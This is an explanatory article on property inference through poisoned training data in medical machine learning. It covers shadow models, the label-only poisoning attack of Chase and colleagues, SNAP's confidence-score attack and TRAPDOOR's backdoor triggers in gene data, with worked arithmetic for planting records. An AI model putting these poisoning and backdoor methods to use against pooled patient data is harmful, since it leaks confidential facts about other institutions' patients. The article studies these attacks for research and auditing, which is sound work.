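# Property inference and dataset-bias leakage through poisoned training data in medical machine learning

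## What can a trained model reveal about the data behind it?

Property inference, also called distribution inference, means using a trained machine-learning model to work out what share of its training data has a given property, such as what share of the patients are women. This is a fact about the whole dataset, which the owner may want to keep private even if it identifies no single patient. Anyone who can add records to the dataset before training can choose records that make this fact easier to infer from the finished model. Medical datasets are exposed to this because they often combine records from many institutions. The leak may also be useful for auditing. *TRAPDOOR* (Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2021) proposed planting records to find out whether a cancer dataset over-represents one group of patients.

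Suppose that ten hospitals pool their patient records, and a company trains a model on the pool to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One hospital wants to know how many of the other nine's patients are women, how many are white, and how many are in intensive care. It cannot read their records, but it can query the finished model, and it supplied a tenth of the training data. Epic Cosmos is a real pool of this kind. It gathers records from healthcare organisations in the United States, and researchers had published 121 studies using it by the time of *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025).

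### Records, labels and classifiers

A record in the pool is a row of measurements, called features, for one patient: age, temperature, heart rate and blood results. Each record also has a label, the answer the company wants the model to predict, which here is "sepsis" or "no sepsis". The labelled records make up the training set. A classifier is a model that takes a new patient's features and returns one of the possible labels, or classes. Most classifiers compute a predicted probability for each class and report the class with the highest one.

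Logistic regression is among the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%. Training finds the weights that make the labels in the training set most probable. Neural networks chain many such steps and can have billions of weights, which also come from fitting the training set.

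Because a model fits its training data, its outputs can reveal the make-up of that data. In an invented example, a classifier predicts sepsis without sex as a feature. A certain pattern of temperature and blood pressure is equally common in women and men, but 60% of the women who have it develop sepsis, compared with 20% of the men. If a share t of the training patients are women, the sepsis rate among everyone with the pattern is 0.6t + 0.2(1 − t), or 0.2 + 0.4t. A classifier that fits its data well will return roughly that probability, which is 0.32 if 30% of the patients are women and 0.48 if 70% are. A hospital that knows the two sepsis rates from its own patients can therefore estimate t from the classifier's output.

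The attack is harder if the company's software shows only the label, because probabilities of 0.32 and 0.48 both give "no sepsis". The hospital then has to find a pattern whose probability is above 0.5 in one case and below 0.5 in the other. If women and men with the same measurements always have the same risk, a perfectly fitted classifier returns the same probabilities for every value of t.

### One person or the whole dataset

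The more familiar privacy worry is membership inference, which means working out from a trained model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider could do this just by querying the model, because models often behave differently on records from their training set than on new ones. The attack was more than 70% accurate against a model built from Texas hospital-discharge records. If a model concerns one disease, learning that a patient's record helped to train it can reveal that the patient has the disease.

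Property inference reveals characteristics of a training dataset as a whole, not of individual patients. In an example from *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026), an insurance company queries a hospital's sepsis classifier, compares its accuracy across age and race groups, and infers from the gaps whether the training records came mostly from intensive care or from the emergency department. The inferred property can also be largely unrelated to the model's task. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) gives the example of inferring the sex ratio of a patient dataset from a model that outlines tumours in scans.

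The two problems also call for different protection. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes what a model reveals. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, point out that this does nothing against property inference. In a pool of 10,000 patients, removing one record shifts the share of women by about a hundredth of a percentage point at most, so hiding each individual does not hide the share. They also acknowledge that the idea of a leak is awkward here, because machine learning is meant to capture statistical facts about data. A sepsis model should encode how blood pressure relates to sepsis. The worrying leaks are of facts that the owners never meant to share and that the prediction task did not require, such as how many women the other nine hospitals treat.

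Ateniese, Felici and colleagues first described property inference in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). One of their examples was medical, inferring whether a diagnostic model's training set held equal numbers of men and women, but their experiments were on speech and network traffic. They assumed an attacker who had a complete copy of the target model and wanted to learn what made a competitor's product better. The attacker trains many classifiers of the same type as the target, some on data with the property and some on data without it, then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters.

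In the speech experiment, the property was that every speaker in the training set had an Indian accent. The meta-classifier's "Indian" predictions were correct 75% of the time, rising to 95% when the researchers kept only the five most informative phonemes. In the traffic experiment, they trained 70 classifiers, half of them on web traffic that all went to Google's search engine, and "Google" predictions were correct about 95% of the time. These results seem less impressive on closer inspection because the percentages measure predictions for single phonemes and single stored data points, not whole classifiers, and the training sets were deliberately lopsided.

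The traffic classifiers were also support vector machines, which store some of their training records, so a leak is less surprising.

Neural networks posed a further difficulty because reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of a network's weights but not its behaviour. Two equivalent networks can therefore give a meta-classifier quite different inputs. *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by describing networks in ways that ignore the order of neurons. Ganju's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), compared three kinds of description on synthetic data, US census records and images of handwritten digits. Treating the network as a group of unordered sets extracted the most information.

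### The distinguishing game

To measure how much a model leaks, researchers borrowed a device from cryptography: a game between an attacker and a challenger, who stands in for the model's owner. In the version that Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, use, the property is a yes-or-no function f of a record, with f = 1 if the patient is female, say, and f = 0 otherwise. The share t is the average of f over the dataset. Both players know two candidate shares, t₀ and a larger t₁, perhaps 30% and 70%. Without any planted records, the game runs as follows:

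1. The challenger secretly flips a fair coin to choose between t₀ and t₁, and draws a training set from a population with that share of women.
2. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
3. The attacker examines the model and answers t₀ or t₁.

How an attacker can examine a model depends on their access to it. Ateniese and colleagues assumed white-box access, in which the attacker has the model itself, including its weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit records and read the model's outputs. Chase and colleagues assume the most restricted form of black-box access, in which the model returns only a label, without a probability.

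Random guessing is right half the time in the game, so the raw success rate overstates how much an attacker learns from the model. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the attacker's advantage, (P − G) / (1 − G), where P is the success rate and G is the rate the attacker could reach without the model. With a fair coin, G is one half, and an attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. The correction also matters outside the game. If nine pools in ten are known to be mostly male, an attacker who always answers "mostly male" is right 90% of the time without using the model.

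The game's difficulty depends heavily on the two candidate shares. Telling 20% from 90% is much easier than telling 20% from 30%, and Suri and Evans criticize most earlier experiments for using widely separated shares, often with one at 0% or 100%. The attacker also knows that one of the two candidates is correct. A curious hospital wouldn't know this and would probably want an estimate of the share instead. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) describe the special case where t₀ is zero and the attacker asks whether the property occurs in the data at all, which could be the more sensitive question for a rare diagnosis.

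### Shadow models

An attacker who sees a probability of 0.41 from the sepsis model needs something to compare it with. To get a comparison, the attacker trains shadow models on similar data of known composition and learns from them how the target model would behave. Shokri and colleagues introduced the term "shadow models" in their work on membership inference, but Ateniese and colleagues had already trained many classifiers for the same purpose.

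The curious hospital could use its own records to assemble fifty training sets with 30% women and fifty with 70%, and train a sepsis model on each. It would then run the same test patients through all hundred models and train a meta-classifier to predict from the outputs which group a model belongs to. Finally, it would run those patients through the company's model and feed the outputs to the meta-classifier. With shadow models trained on many different shares of women, the same method can estimate the share in the company's training data.

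All this training takes a lot of computing power when the target model is large. The method also assumes that the attacker's data resembles the target's. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the two datasets differ only in how common the property is, so women in one dataset resemble women in the other, and likewise for men. Real hospitals also differ in their patients' ages, equipment and record-keeping, and a meta-classifier could easily mistake one of those differences for a difference in sex ratio.

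Huang and colleagues applied property inference to language models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. They tried to infer the share of female patients, which was about 64% in one dataset of 29,791 conversations, and how often mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth came up. Their shadow-model attack compared how often models used certain words. A simpler attack, which needed no shadow models, prompted the target model to produce many patient messages and counted how many came from women. Counting worked well on models trained to reproduce both sides of the conversation, but the shadow-model attack did better when models were trained to produce only the doctor's replies and the property showed mainly in the patient's question. *QuanText* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that other researchers have attacked image generators by counting generated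 samples in the same way.

### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

So far the curious hospital has only looked at the model, but it also contributed records, so it could poison the training data. Poisoning means adding or altering training records to change how the trained model behaves. The poisoning rate p is the fraction of the training set that is planted, so 500 planted records in a pool of 10,000 give a rate of 5%. In the game, the attacker supplies pn of the n records before training, the challenger draws the other (1 − p)n, and the question is only about the share among the challenger's records. Chase and colleagues were the first to study poisoning as a way to make a model leak more, whereas earlier work had mostly used it to make models less accurate.

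A backdoor is a more selective kind of sabotage. The poisoner picks a trigger, such as an unusual value or pattern in an input, and adds training records that pair it with a label of the poisoner's choosing. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, while its outputs for other inputs barely change. Backdoor accuracy is the share of test records with the trigger that the model assigns the chosen label.

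Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors in neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). They first trained a model to misread handwritten digits whenever a small mark appeared in the corner of the image. Then they trained a street-sign detector to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if it had a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so a buyer who tests the model only on ordinary images will find nothing wrong. The backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the American detector on Swedish signs, and the new detector did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

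Gu and colleagues' attacker trained the whole model and could change any setting, but the curious hospital controls only the records it sends in. A backdoor reveals something about the rest of the dataset only if that data affects how easy the backdoor is to plant. TRAPDOOR relies on this effect.

### Three meanings of dataset bias

Sarkar and Maniatakos present their method as a detector of dataset bias, a term that covers several faults. One is representation bias, in which one group makes up a disproportionate share of the records. The sepsis pool would have this bias if it held 7,000 men and 3,000 women. Representation bias can be hard to spot if nobody recorded the relevant attribute or if the contributors will not show each other their data. Researchers must choose what counts as disproportionate. Sarkar and Maniatakos call a dataset biased when a group's share is at least five percentage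 points away from 50%. Under this rule, a dataset of prostate-cancer patients is biased towards men.

Suppose that only 500 of the 10,000 patients have the label "sepsis". This is class imbalance, which concerns the labels the model has to predict, not the groups the patients belong to. The company can see it by counting labels, and standard methods exist for correcting it.

Label bias means that the labels are systematically wrong or skewed for one group. If doctors at some of the hospitals miss sepsis more often in women, some women who had it will be labeled "no sepsis" in the pool. Adding more women from the same hospitals would not help, because their records would contain the same missed diagnoses. Counting the records would not reveal the problem either, since a pool can be half female, with a plausible number of sepsis cases, and still train a model to overlook sepsis in women.

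## How can planted records make a model reveal a group's share of the data?

The curious hospital can learn how many women the other nine hospitals treated without using a trigger. It contributes ordinary-looking records of women, all labeled "sepsis", and the model trains on them alongside the genuine records of women in the pool. The fewer genuine records there are, the more the planted ones change the model's predictions for women. Chase and colleagues turned this idea into an attack that uses only the labels a model returns.

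### How planted records tip a prediction

The attacker chooses a property, such as "the patient is female", and collects records that have it. The attacker labels them all 1 (here, "sepsis"), regardless of the true outcome, and adds them to the pooled training data without seeing anyone else's records. After training, the attacker queries the model about women whose outcome would be uncertain even without the planted records. A modest number of these records can change the prediction for a woman whose measurements lead to sepsis 40% of the time, but not for a woman who is plainly healthy.

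Suppose the pool holds 10,000 records and the hospital uses its whole tenth for the attack, planting 1,000 records of women. One woman in ten has a certain pattern of temperature and blood results, and 40% of women with that pattern really have sepsis. The planted records include 100 women with the pattern, all labelled "sepsis". If 30% of the 9,000 genuine patients are women, 270 of them have the pattern and 108 of those have sepsis. The training data then has 208 "sepsis" labels among the 370 records of women with the pattern, or 56%, so the model predicts sepsis for such women. If 70% of the genuine patients are women, the figure is 352 out of 730, or 48%, and the model predicts no sepsis.

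In general, let p be the poisoning rate, t the share of women among the genuine records, and q the probability of label 1 for women with these measurements in the clean data. Planted records make up p / (p + t(1 − p)) of the training records for such women. All of the planted records have label 1, and the genuine ones have it with probability q, so the probability of label 1 after poisoning is

p / (p + t(1 − p)) + q · t(1 − p) / (p + t(1 − p)).

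With p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, this comes to about 0.56 for t = 0.3 and 0.48 for t = 0.7, as in the example. The result doesn't depend on how common the pattern is, as long as the planted women's records have the same mix of measurements as the genuine ones. Without poisoning, p is zero and the probability is q for every value of t, so a perfectly fitted model that has sex among its features would give the same output for this query however many women's records it had trained on.

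For q below one half, the model switches to label 1 if the share of women, t, is less than p / ((1 − p)(1 − 2q)). At 10% poisoning, this threshold is 56% for women with q = 0.4 and 37% for women with q = 0.35. If the model predicts sepsis for women with q = 0.4 and no sepsis for women with q = 0.35, the share of women must lie between 37% and 56%. Women with q = 0.45 are useless as queries, because the planted records change their prediction to sepsis even if every genuine patient is a woman.

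The attacker can also plant records without the property, or use label 0. Chase and colleagues plant records from whichever group they expect to be rarer, because fewer genuine records contradict a false rule about a rare group. They give those records the label less common in that group. The property does not have to be a column in the data, but the formula assumes that the record's features determine it.

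### What the theorem assumes

Chase and colleagues prove that the attack works under two conditions. The first is that the learning algorithm is close to optimal on both clean and poisoned data, meaning that with high probability it produces a model whose error rate is only slightly above the lowest possible. The second is that the population includes enough people who have the property and whose outcomes are uncertain to the right degree, which in the example is a clean probability of sepsis between about 0.31 and 0.42. Outside that range, the model gives the same label whether women make up 30% or 70% of the genuine records.

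Each time a model gives an uncertain patient the less likely label, its error rate rises above the minimum. A near-optimal model can make only a few such mistakes, so if there are enough uncertain patients, it must give most of them the label that the poisoned data supports. That label depends on the share of women, so the attacker can query many of these patients and infer the share from the majority answer. The theorem requires more uncertain patients when the learner is further from optimal or when the poisoned probabilities are too close to one half.

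The formula also implies that close shares are harder to tell apart. If the hospital wanted to distinguish 30% women from 35%, still at 10% poisoning, the useful range of clean probabilities would shrink to roughly 0.31 to 0.34. Few patients may fall in such a narrow range, and the hospital would have to estimate their probabilities very accurately to find them.

Better models leak more, because this attack exploits how well a model has learned the general pattern. Privacy attacks on individuals, by contrast, often exploit overfitting, in which a model memorizes peculiarities of its training records.

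### The experiments on census records and emails

Real learning algorithms are not optimal, and a real attacker does not know the clean probabilities. To find uncertain cases, Chase and colleagues trained many models on their own data, half with the property and half without, and kept the cases for which between 30% and 70% of the models predicted label 1. They then trained shadow models and a simple linear meta-classifier in the usual way, except that they added the same planted records to every shadow model's training data.

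The researchers tested the attack on 299,285 US census records from the mid-1990s, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and on 33,717 emails from the energy company Enron, with a spam filter. The attacker tried to tell whether women made up 40% or 60% of the census training records, whether Black people made up 10% or 25%, and whether 5% or 10% of the emails had a negative tone. The training data had no column for tone, so the researchers computed it from the words with a separate program. With 9 to 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack was right more than 90% of the time in all the experiments. On the census data, 4 to 5% was enough to reach that accuracy.

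In their most revealing test, Chase and colleagues added a random yes-or-no column to each dataset as the property to infer. The column was unrelated to the other features and to the label, so a well-trained model's predictions should not depend on it. The white-box attack of Ganju and colleagues, which used no poisoning, did barely better than chance on this property.

| Property in the census data | White-box attack, no poisoning | Label-only attack, no poisoning | Label-only attack with poisoning |
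|---|---|---|---|
| Random added column | 52% | 50% | 100% (at 5%) |
| Sex | 96% | 61% | 99% (at 3%) |
| Race | 95% | 55% | 97% (at 5%) |

An attacker who could read the model's weights already succeeded about 95% of the time for sex and race, so poisoning mainly made up for poorer access. For the random column, poisoning created a leak where there had been almost none. The planted records trained the model to rely on the column, and how strongly it did so depended on how many genuine records contradicted them. A hospital in the sepsis pool could presumably target any recorded property found among its own patients, even one unrelated to sepsis.

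Most of these experiments used logistic regression and training sets of only 1,000 or 2,000 records. On the census data, the attack's accuracy fell from 100% against a neural network with one small hidden layer to 81% against a network with five hidden layers. Chase and colleagues had expected this, because a complex network trained on 1,000 records generalizes worse. With 10,000 training records, accuracy against the five-layer network rose to 92%, but they also used more shadow models, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

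Planting too many records can make the attack less accurate. With enough of them, the model predicts label 1 for the target group whatever its true share, so its predictions no longer reveal that share. In one experiment on the Enron emails, accuracy began to fall at a poisoning rate of about 30%.

Poisoning also changes the model's ordinary predictions. Because the planted records had label 1, poisoned models predicted that label more often, so they caught more true cases but also raised more false alarms. Chase and colleagues thought the change was too small for someone who only queried the model to notice, but they acknowledged that someone who inspected the training data might notice the planted records.

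### SNAP and the use of confidence scores

The 2021 attack needed hundreds of shadow models and, for some properties, many planted records. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) reduced both by using the model's predicted probabilities, or confidence scores, instead of just its labels.

In SNAP, the attacker takes records with the property and that group's most common label, then switches the label to the other one. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether 1% or 3.5% of the pool's patients have a particular chronic disease, and 90% of the patients with that disease do not develop sepsis. The hospital plants 40 records of patients with the disease, all labeled "sepsis", for a poisoning rate of 0.4% in a pool of 10,000. These 40 records conflict with about 90 genuine "no sepsis" records from patients with the disease if the share is 1%, and with about 314 if it is 3.5%.

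Let r be the number of planted records for each genuine record that has both the property and the usual label, which is about 0.45 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. In symbols, r = p / (π(1 − p)t), where π is the fraction of the group with the usual label. SNAP's main theorem concerns the odds of the planted label, meaning its probability divided by the probability of the usual label:

new odds = r + (1 + r) × old odds.

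If the clean model gives a patient with the disease a 10% chance of sepsis (odds of 0.11), the poisoned model predicts about 38% when the disease affects 1% of the pool, but only 20% when it affects 3.5%. The label is "no sepsis" in both cases, so an attacker could not distinguish them using this patient's label, but could easily do so using the predicted probability.

The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Its proof also treats every genuine record with the patient's features as having the usual label. Counting the records directly instead gives new odds equal to r plus the old odds, which lowers the figures of 38% and 20% by a percentage point or two. In practice, the attacker also has to know how common the usual label is within the group, because the share t appears in the formula only in the product πt.

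### Two bell curves and a threshold

In practice the attacker queries many records from the group. SNAP converts each confidence score to its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the logits for a group roughly follow a bell curve. Planting records moves the curve towards the chosen label, and further when the group is small.

The curve also becomes narrower, which makes the two cases easier to separate. Two patients with clean probabilities of 2% and 20% have logits about 2.5 apart. If r is 0.45, then by the theorem their poisoned logits are only about 0.5 apart. The gap shrinks because poisoning adds at least 0.45 to both patients' odds, which is large compared with their original odds.

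The attacker trains a few shadow models for each candidate share, with the planted records included, and fits a bell curve to each share's logits. The attacker then chooses the threshold that minimizes the combined probability of the two possible mistakes. If the curves are equally wide, the threshold is halfway between their peaks. The attacker queries the real model and chooses the smaller share if most of the model's logits lie above the threshold.

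SNAP needed no more than four shadow models for each candidate share, and often fewer. It only has to estimate the centre and width of two curves, and a single shadow model supplies hundreds of logits for that. A meta-classifier learns from whole models, so each shadow model gives it only one training example.

### How much SNAP improved on the older attack

Chaudhari and colleagues tested 18 properties on four datasets. These were the census data, a smaller set of 48,842 census records called Adult, records of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, and photographs of celebrities. In their strongest result, on Adult, the attacker had to tell whether women working in sales made up 1% or 3.5% of the training data. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, SNAP was right 96% of the time.

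Larger groups required more planted records, typically about 5% of the training set, because there were more genuine records to outweigh. Planting records from only a subgroup reduced this number. In a test of whether white men made up 15% or 30% of the Adult dataset, planting only records of white men who had never married reduced the poisoning needed for 90% accuracy from 5% to 1%. A hospital could similarly plant records of women over 80 to estimate the share of all women in other hospitals' data, but only if it knew roughly what fraction of those hospitals' female patients were over 80.

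In a comparison on the census data with 3% poisoning, SNAP was 91% accurate at telling whether women made up 30% or 50% of the records, while the older attack was 57% accurate. SNAP also ran about 56 times faster, taking 14 seconds instead of nearly 13 minutes. According to slides from a course at Northeastern University, where most of the SNAP team worked, SNAP needed four to six times fewer planted records.

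The comparison of 91% with 57% probably overstates SNAP's advantage. SNAP had access to confidence scores, while the older attack was designed to work without them. Chase and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy for the older attack at the same poisoning rate when the property was sex, although they were distinguishing a 40% share from a 60% share. Their code was not public, so the SNAP team wrote its own version with their help, and the 57% figure may partly reflect the particular settings used.

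A version of SNAP that uses only labels allows a fairer comparison with the older attack. The attacker chooses a poisoning rate high enough to change the group's label if the group's share is small, but not if it is large. At 4.5% poisoning, this version was 98% accurate for sex, against 70% for the older attack. For race, the figures were 100% and 97%. SNAP was ahead on all four properties tested, although the poisoning rates came from its own theory and may still have favoured it.

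Like the older attack, SNAP did worse against models that overfitted. Its accuracy was at least 17 percentage points lower against a six-layer network than against a two-layer one.

### Is the group there at all?

When the smaller candidate share is zero, the attack becomes a property existence test, which checks whether the group is in the data at all and needs very little poisoning. If the pool has no genuine patients with a certain rare disease, the model learns about that disease only from the hospital's planted records. Records from even a few genuine patients would provide contrary evidence.

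Chaudhari and colleagues tested this with three groups, such as people born in Germany, that made up between 0.05% and 0.2% of the records when present. With eight planted records, the attack was right at least 95% of the time for all three groups. Without planted records, its accuracy was between 29% and 62%, no better overall than guessing.

This attack is close to membership inference, but the attacker does not need to know any particular person's full record. Tramèr et al. (2022) showed that planted records can also make a model leak more about individual records that other people contributed. If a disease is rare enough, the two kinds of attack are almost the same, because learning that the pool includes someone with the disease may be enough to identify the patient.

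### Searching for the exact share

SNAP can also estimate the share when the attacker doesn't have two candidate values to choose between. The attacker first guesses 50%, trains shadow models on data with that share and the planted records, and compares their logits with the real model's. If the planted records moved the real model's logits further than the shadow models', the true share must be smaller, and the next guess is 25%; otherwise, it is 75%. The attacker keeps halving the range and stops when the logits mostly overlap or after six guesses. With two shadow models per guess, the search needs at most 12, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues say earlier estimation methods need thousands.

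Their average estimates for four large groups were as follows, with the first two groups from the census data and the others from Adult.

| Group | True share | No poisoning | 1% poisoning | 3% poisoning | 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.1% | 30.3% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Black people | 10.2% | 17.5% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Private-sector workers | 40.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
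| White men | 43.0% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The estimates for Black people are good even at 1% poisoning. Those for the larger groups are less convincing, because the search starts at 50%. An average of exactly 50.0% suggests that the search stopped at its first guess, which is close to the true share of women. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the search as precise to a tenth of a percentage point, but six guesses can narrow the range only to about 1.6 points.

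The attack worked better on smaller groups. Construction workers made up 3.0% of the census records, and the estimate improved from 32.6% without poisoning to 3.1% with 1% poisoning. The attacker also did not need to choose the poisoning rate precisely. For divorced men, who made up 5.4% of the Adult dataset, planting ten times the best amount still gave an estimate within 1.5 points of the true share.

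### From census data to hospitals

None of these datasets is medical. Most of the models were small, although the photograph experiments used a larger image network. In the one experiment on inferring the share of people wearing earrings, SNAP reached only 79% accuracy, even with 10% poisoning.

The experiments also gave the attacker unusually suitable data, because its records of women came from the same source as the victim's. Chase and colleagues set aside about a third of each dataset for the attacker's shadow models, and Chaudhari and colleagues gave the attacker half. A hospital carrying out the attack would have to plant records of its own patients and query the model with them, and neither team measured how much differences between hospitals would reduce the attack's accuracy.

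Both attacks are several years old, and no stronger attack based on planted records seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The September 2026 review of property inference in *QuanText* describes a shift towards attacks on image generators and language models. Huang and colleagues used medical conversations but planted no records.

An attacker can also strengthen property inference without contributing any data. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (Tian, 2023) considered an attacker who tampers with a pre-trained model that the victim then adapts to its own task. The attacker could tell from the adapted model whether the victim's data included records with the target property, even when only 10 of 10,000 had it. The attack scored at least 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with less than 0.65 when the victim started from an ordinary pre-trained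 model.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, strengthened property inference without altering the training data or the model. They made small, deliberate changes to the query images and measured how much change it took to alter the model's answers. Adding these measurements raised the accuracy of property inference against one image classifier from 89% to 96%.

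## How does the trigger-based method TRAPDOOR encode dataset bias in a model?

TRAPDOOR also relies on planted records, but these teach the model a backdoor. How reliably the backdoor works depends partly on how many patients in the dataset belong to each group. Someone who knows how this reliability varies with the share of men, for example, can use it to estimate that share in a dataset they have never seen.

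Sarkar and Maniatakos imagine hospitals, research institutes and collaborative projects uploading genomic data to a cloud service, which trains a classifier to predict a tumour's type from its mutations. The contributors cannot see the whole pool of data, and perhaps nobody knows that it is biased. One contributor, a "benevolent collaborator", wants to find out whether it is, but a hospital with worse motives could follow the same steps. Their experiments used the records of 2,713 cancer patients with eleven types of tumour. In 2023, they and Constantine Doumanidis published a six-page version of the paper with the same main claims at a chip-design conference.

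### Who inserts the triggers?

In one of the 2021 paper's two accounts, the cloud operator inserts the triggers into the training data. The operator must agree to the test and know the sex or race of every patient whose record is used to teach the model about that attribute. An operator who had this information for the whole pool could simply count the patients in each group instead of using triggers.

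In TRAPDOOR, the collaborator sends poisoned records to the cloud and then tests the trained model. The collaborator needs patients of its own whose sex and race it knows, and the cloud must not filter out the poisoned records. The cloud must also train a separate model for each level of poisoning, because the method compares backdoor accuracy across several levels. The collaborator needs only the model's predicted labels to calculate backdoor accuracy.

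### A trigger in gene data

A trigger is harder to place in gene data than in an image, where a poisoner can put it in a corner because the pixels there rarely affect the classification. Each record in the cancer dataset has about 34,000 numbers, which describe how many copies of a gene the tumour has or how damaging its mutations are, and changing any of them might affect the prediction. These numbers also have no fixed range, unlike pixel values, which typically run from 0 to 255.

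The model also makes the backdoor harder to embed. Sarkar and Maniatakos used logistic regression, which has no spare neurons to specialize in the trigger, so the same weights must serve both the genuine task and the backdoor. They therefore began with a trigger in a single gene and added more genes only when one was not enough.

They looked for that gene among the features most closely related to tumour type, ranked by the chi-squared statistic. This is the sum of (O − E)²/E, where O is an observed count and E is the count expected if the feature were unrelated to tumour type. For example, 40 of 100 lung-cancer patients might have a mutation, but only 10 of 100 liver-cancer patients. If the mutation were unrelated to tumour type, about 25 patients in each group would have it and 75 would not. The statistic is 24 in this case, and it would be 0 if the observed counts matched the expected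 ones exactly.

The classifier gives large weights to features like this one, so changing them strongly affects its output. But the planted records could spoil a feature that the genuine task needs. To guard against this, the researchers kept a trigger only if every test record carrying it received the chosen label and accuracy on ordinary records changed by less than one percentage point. They also advise against triggers in genes with a known role in cancer.

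The trigger is a value of the chosen gene that few patients have. Suppose 500 patients in the pool have the same value, and 50 of them have lung cancer. Planting 30 records with that value and the label "lung cancer" raises the proportion with that label from 10% to only 15%. If just two patients have the value, and neither has lung cancer, planting 30 such records raises it from zero to 94%. When Sarkar and Maniatakos tried common values, the model could not learn the trigger.

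This arithmetic is only a rough guide to logistic regression, which multiplies the feature by one weight and so cannot treat each value separately. A rare value at one end of the range should be easier to learn than one in the middle.

Later theory supports the preference for rare values. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that the best trigger shifts a record in the direction in which clean data become sparse fastest. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) similarly showed that, for simple models trained with a squared-error loss, a trigger of fixed size works best in the direction in which clean data vary least, because the clean data do little to counteract the trigger there. Their experiments on photographs showed the same pattern for logistic regression.

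However, the theory does not justify choosing an informative gene as the trigger, because Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. Sarkar and Maniatakos deliberately pick genes that differ between tumour types, and their evidence for this choice is their own trial and error.

### Why backdoor accuracy rises and levels off

With a working trigger, the collaborator can plant different numbers of records and measure backdoor accuracy each time. Sarkar and Maniatakos found that it rises quickly at first and then levels off. They removed outliers and fitted the remaining points with the formula

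a(1 − e^(bx+c)),

where x is the amount of poisoning. The curve starts at a(1 − e^c) and, because b is negative, climbs towards a plateau at a. With the invented values a = 95%, b = −0.1 and c = −0.5, backdoor accuracy is 37% at x = 0, 74% at x = 10, 87% at x = 20 and 94% at x = 40. The starting value isn't zero because the model gives some test records the chosen label even before it has learned the trigger. The formula is a convenient description of the measurements, and it does not come from a theory of how models learn.

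In TRAPDOOR, x is a percentage of the clean records in one class, so x = 10 means 20 planted records for a class with 200 clean ones. The collaborator knows how many records it planted but not how large the class is in the cloud's dataset. It needs the cloud's class sizes, or a good estimate of them, to plot the cloud's results on the same x-axis as its own.

Logistic regression offers a simple explanation for the levelling off. Training usually includes regularization, a penalty on large weights. Suppose the penalty on the trigger's weight w is w²/2, and each planted record has a score of −2 for the chosen label before the trigger's effect. If there are m planted records and the other weights stay fixed, training settles on the value of w for which

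m / (1 + e^(w−2)) = w.

One planted record gives a weight of about 0.8, ten give 2.9 and a hundred give 5.0. Going from ten records to a hundred adds about as much weight as going from one to ten. By then the trigger may already work on most test records, so the extra weight can affect few others.

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) studied the same process in several kinds of image classifier, including logistic regression. The classifiers learned a backdoor faster when poisoned images made up more of the training data, and more slowly when regularization was strong. Some settings produced a model that was accurate on ordinary images but hardly learned the backdoor. The shape of a TRAPDOOR curve must therefore depend on the cloud's training settings as well as its data, so a collaborator who wants to interpret the curve has to copy those settings.

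### How a group's share changes the curve

Sarkar and Maniatakos first tested the effect of group shares on a classifier that predicted a patient's sex from gene data. They removed some of the women from the dataset and repeated the poisoning. With 10% women, the accuracy curve started higher than with equal numbers of women and men, and it levelled off at a higher value after fewer planted records.

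To see why, suppose the planted records are women's records with a trigger and the label "male". In an idealized logistic regression, the score for "male" on a woman's test record with the trigger is the sum of three terms:

ln((1 − t)/t) + g + w.

The first term increases as the share of women, t, falls. The second, g, is the evidence from her other genes, which is usually negative for a woman. The trigger's weight is w. The model predicts "male" if the total is above zero.

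If half the patients are women, the first term is zero, and a woman whose genes contribute −3 gets the label "male" only if w is above 3. If 10% are women, the first term is about 2.2, and any w above 0.8 is enough. At 10%, some women get the wrong label even without the trigger, which raises the start of the curve. If regularization keeps w below 3, the label of the woman in this example will never change in the balanced dataset, however many records the poisoner plants, so the plateau is lower there.

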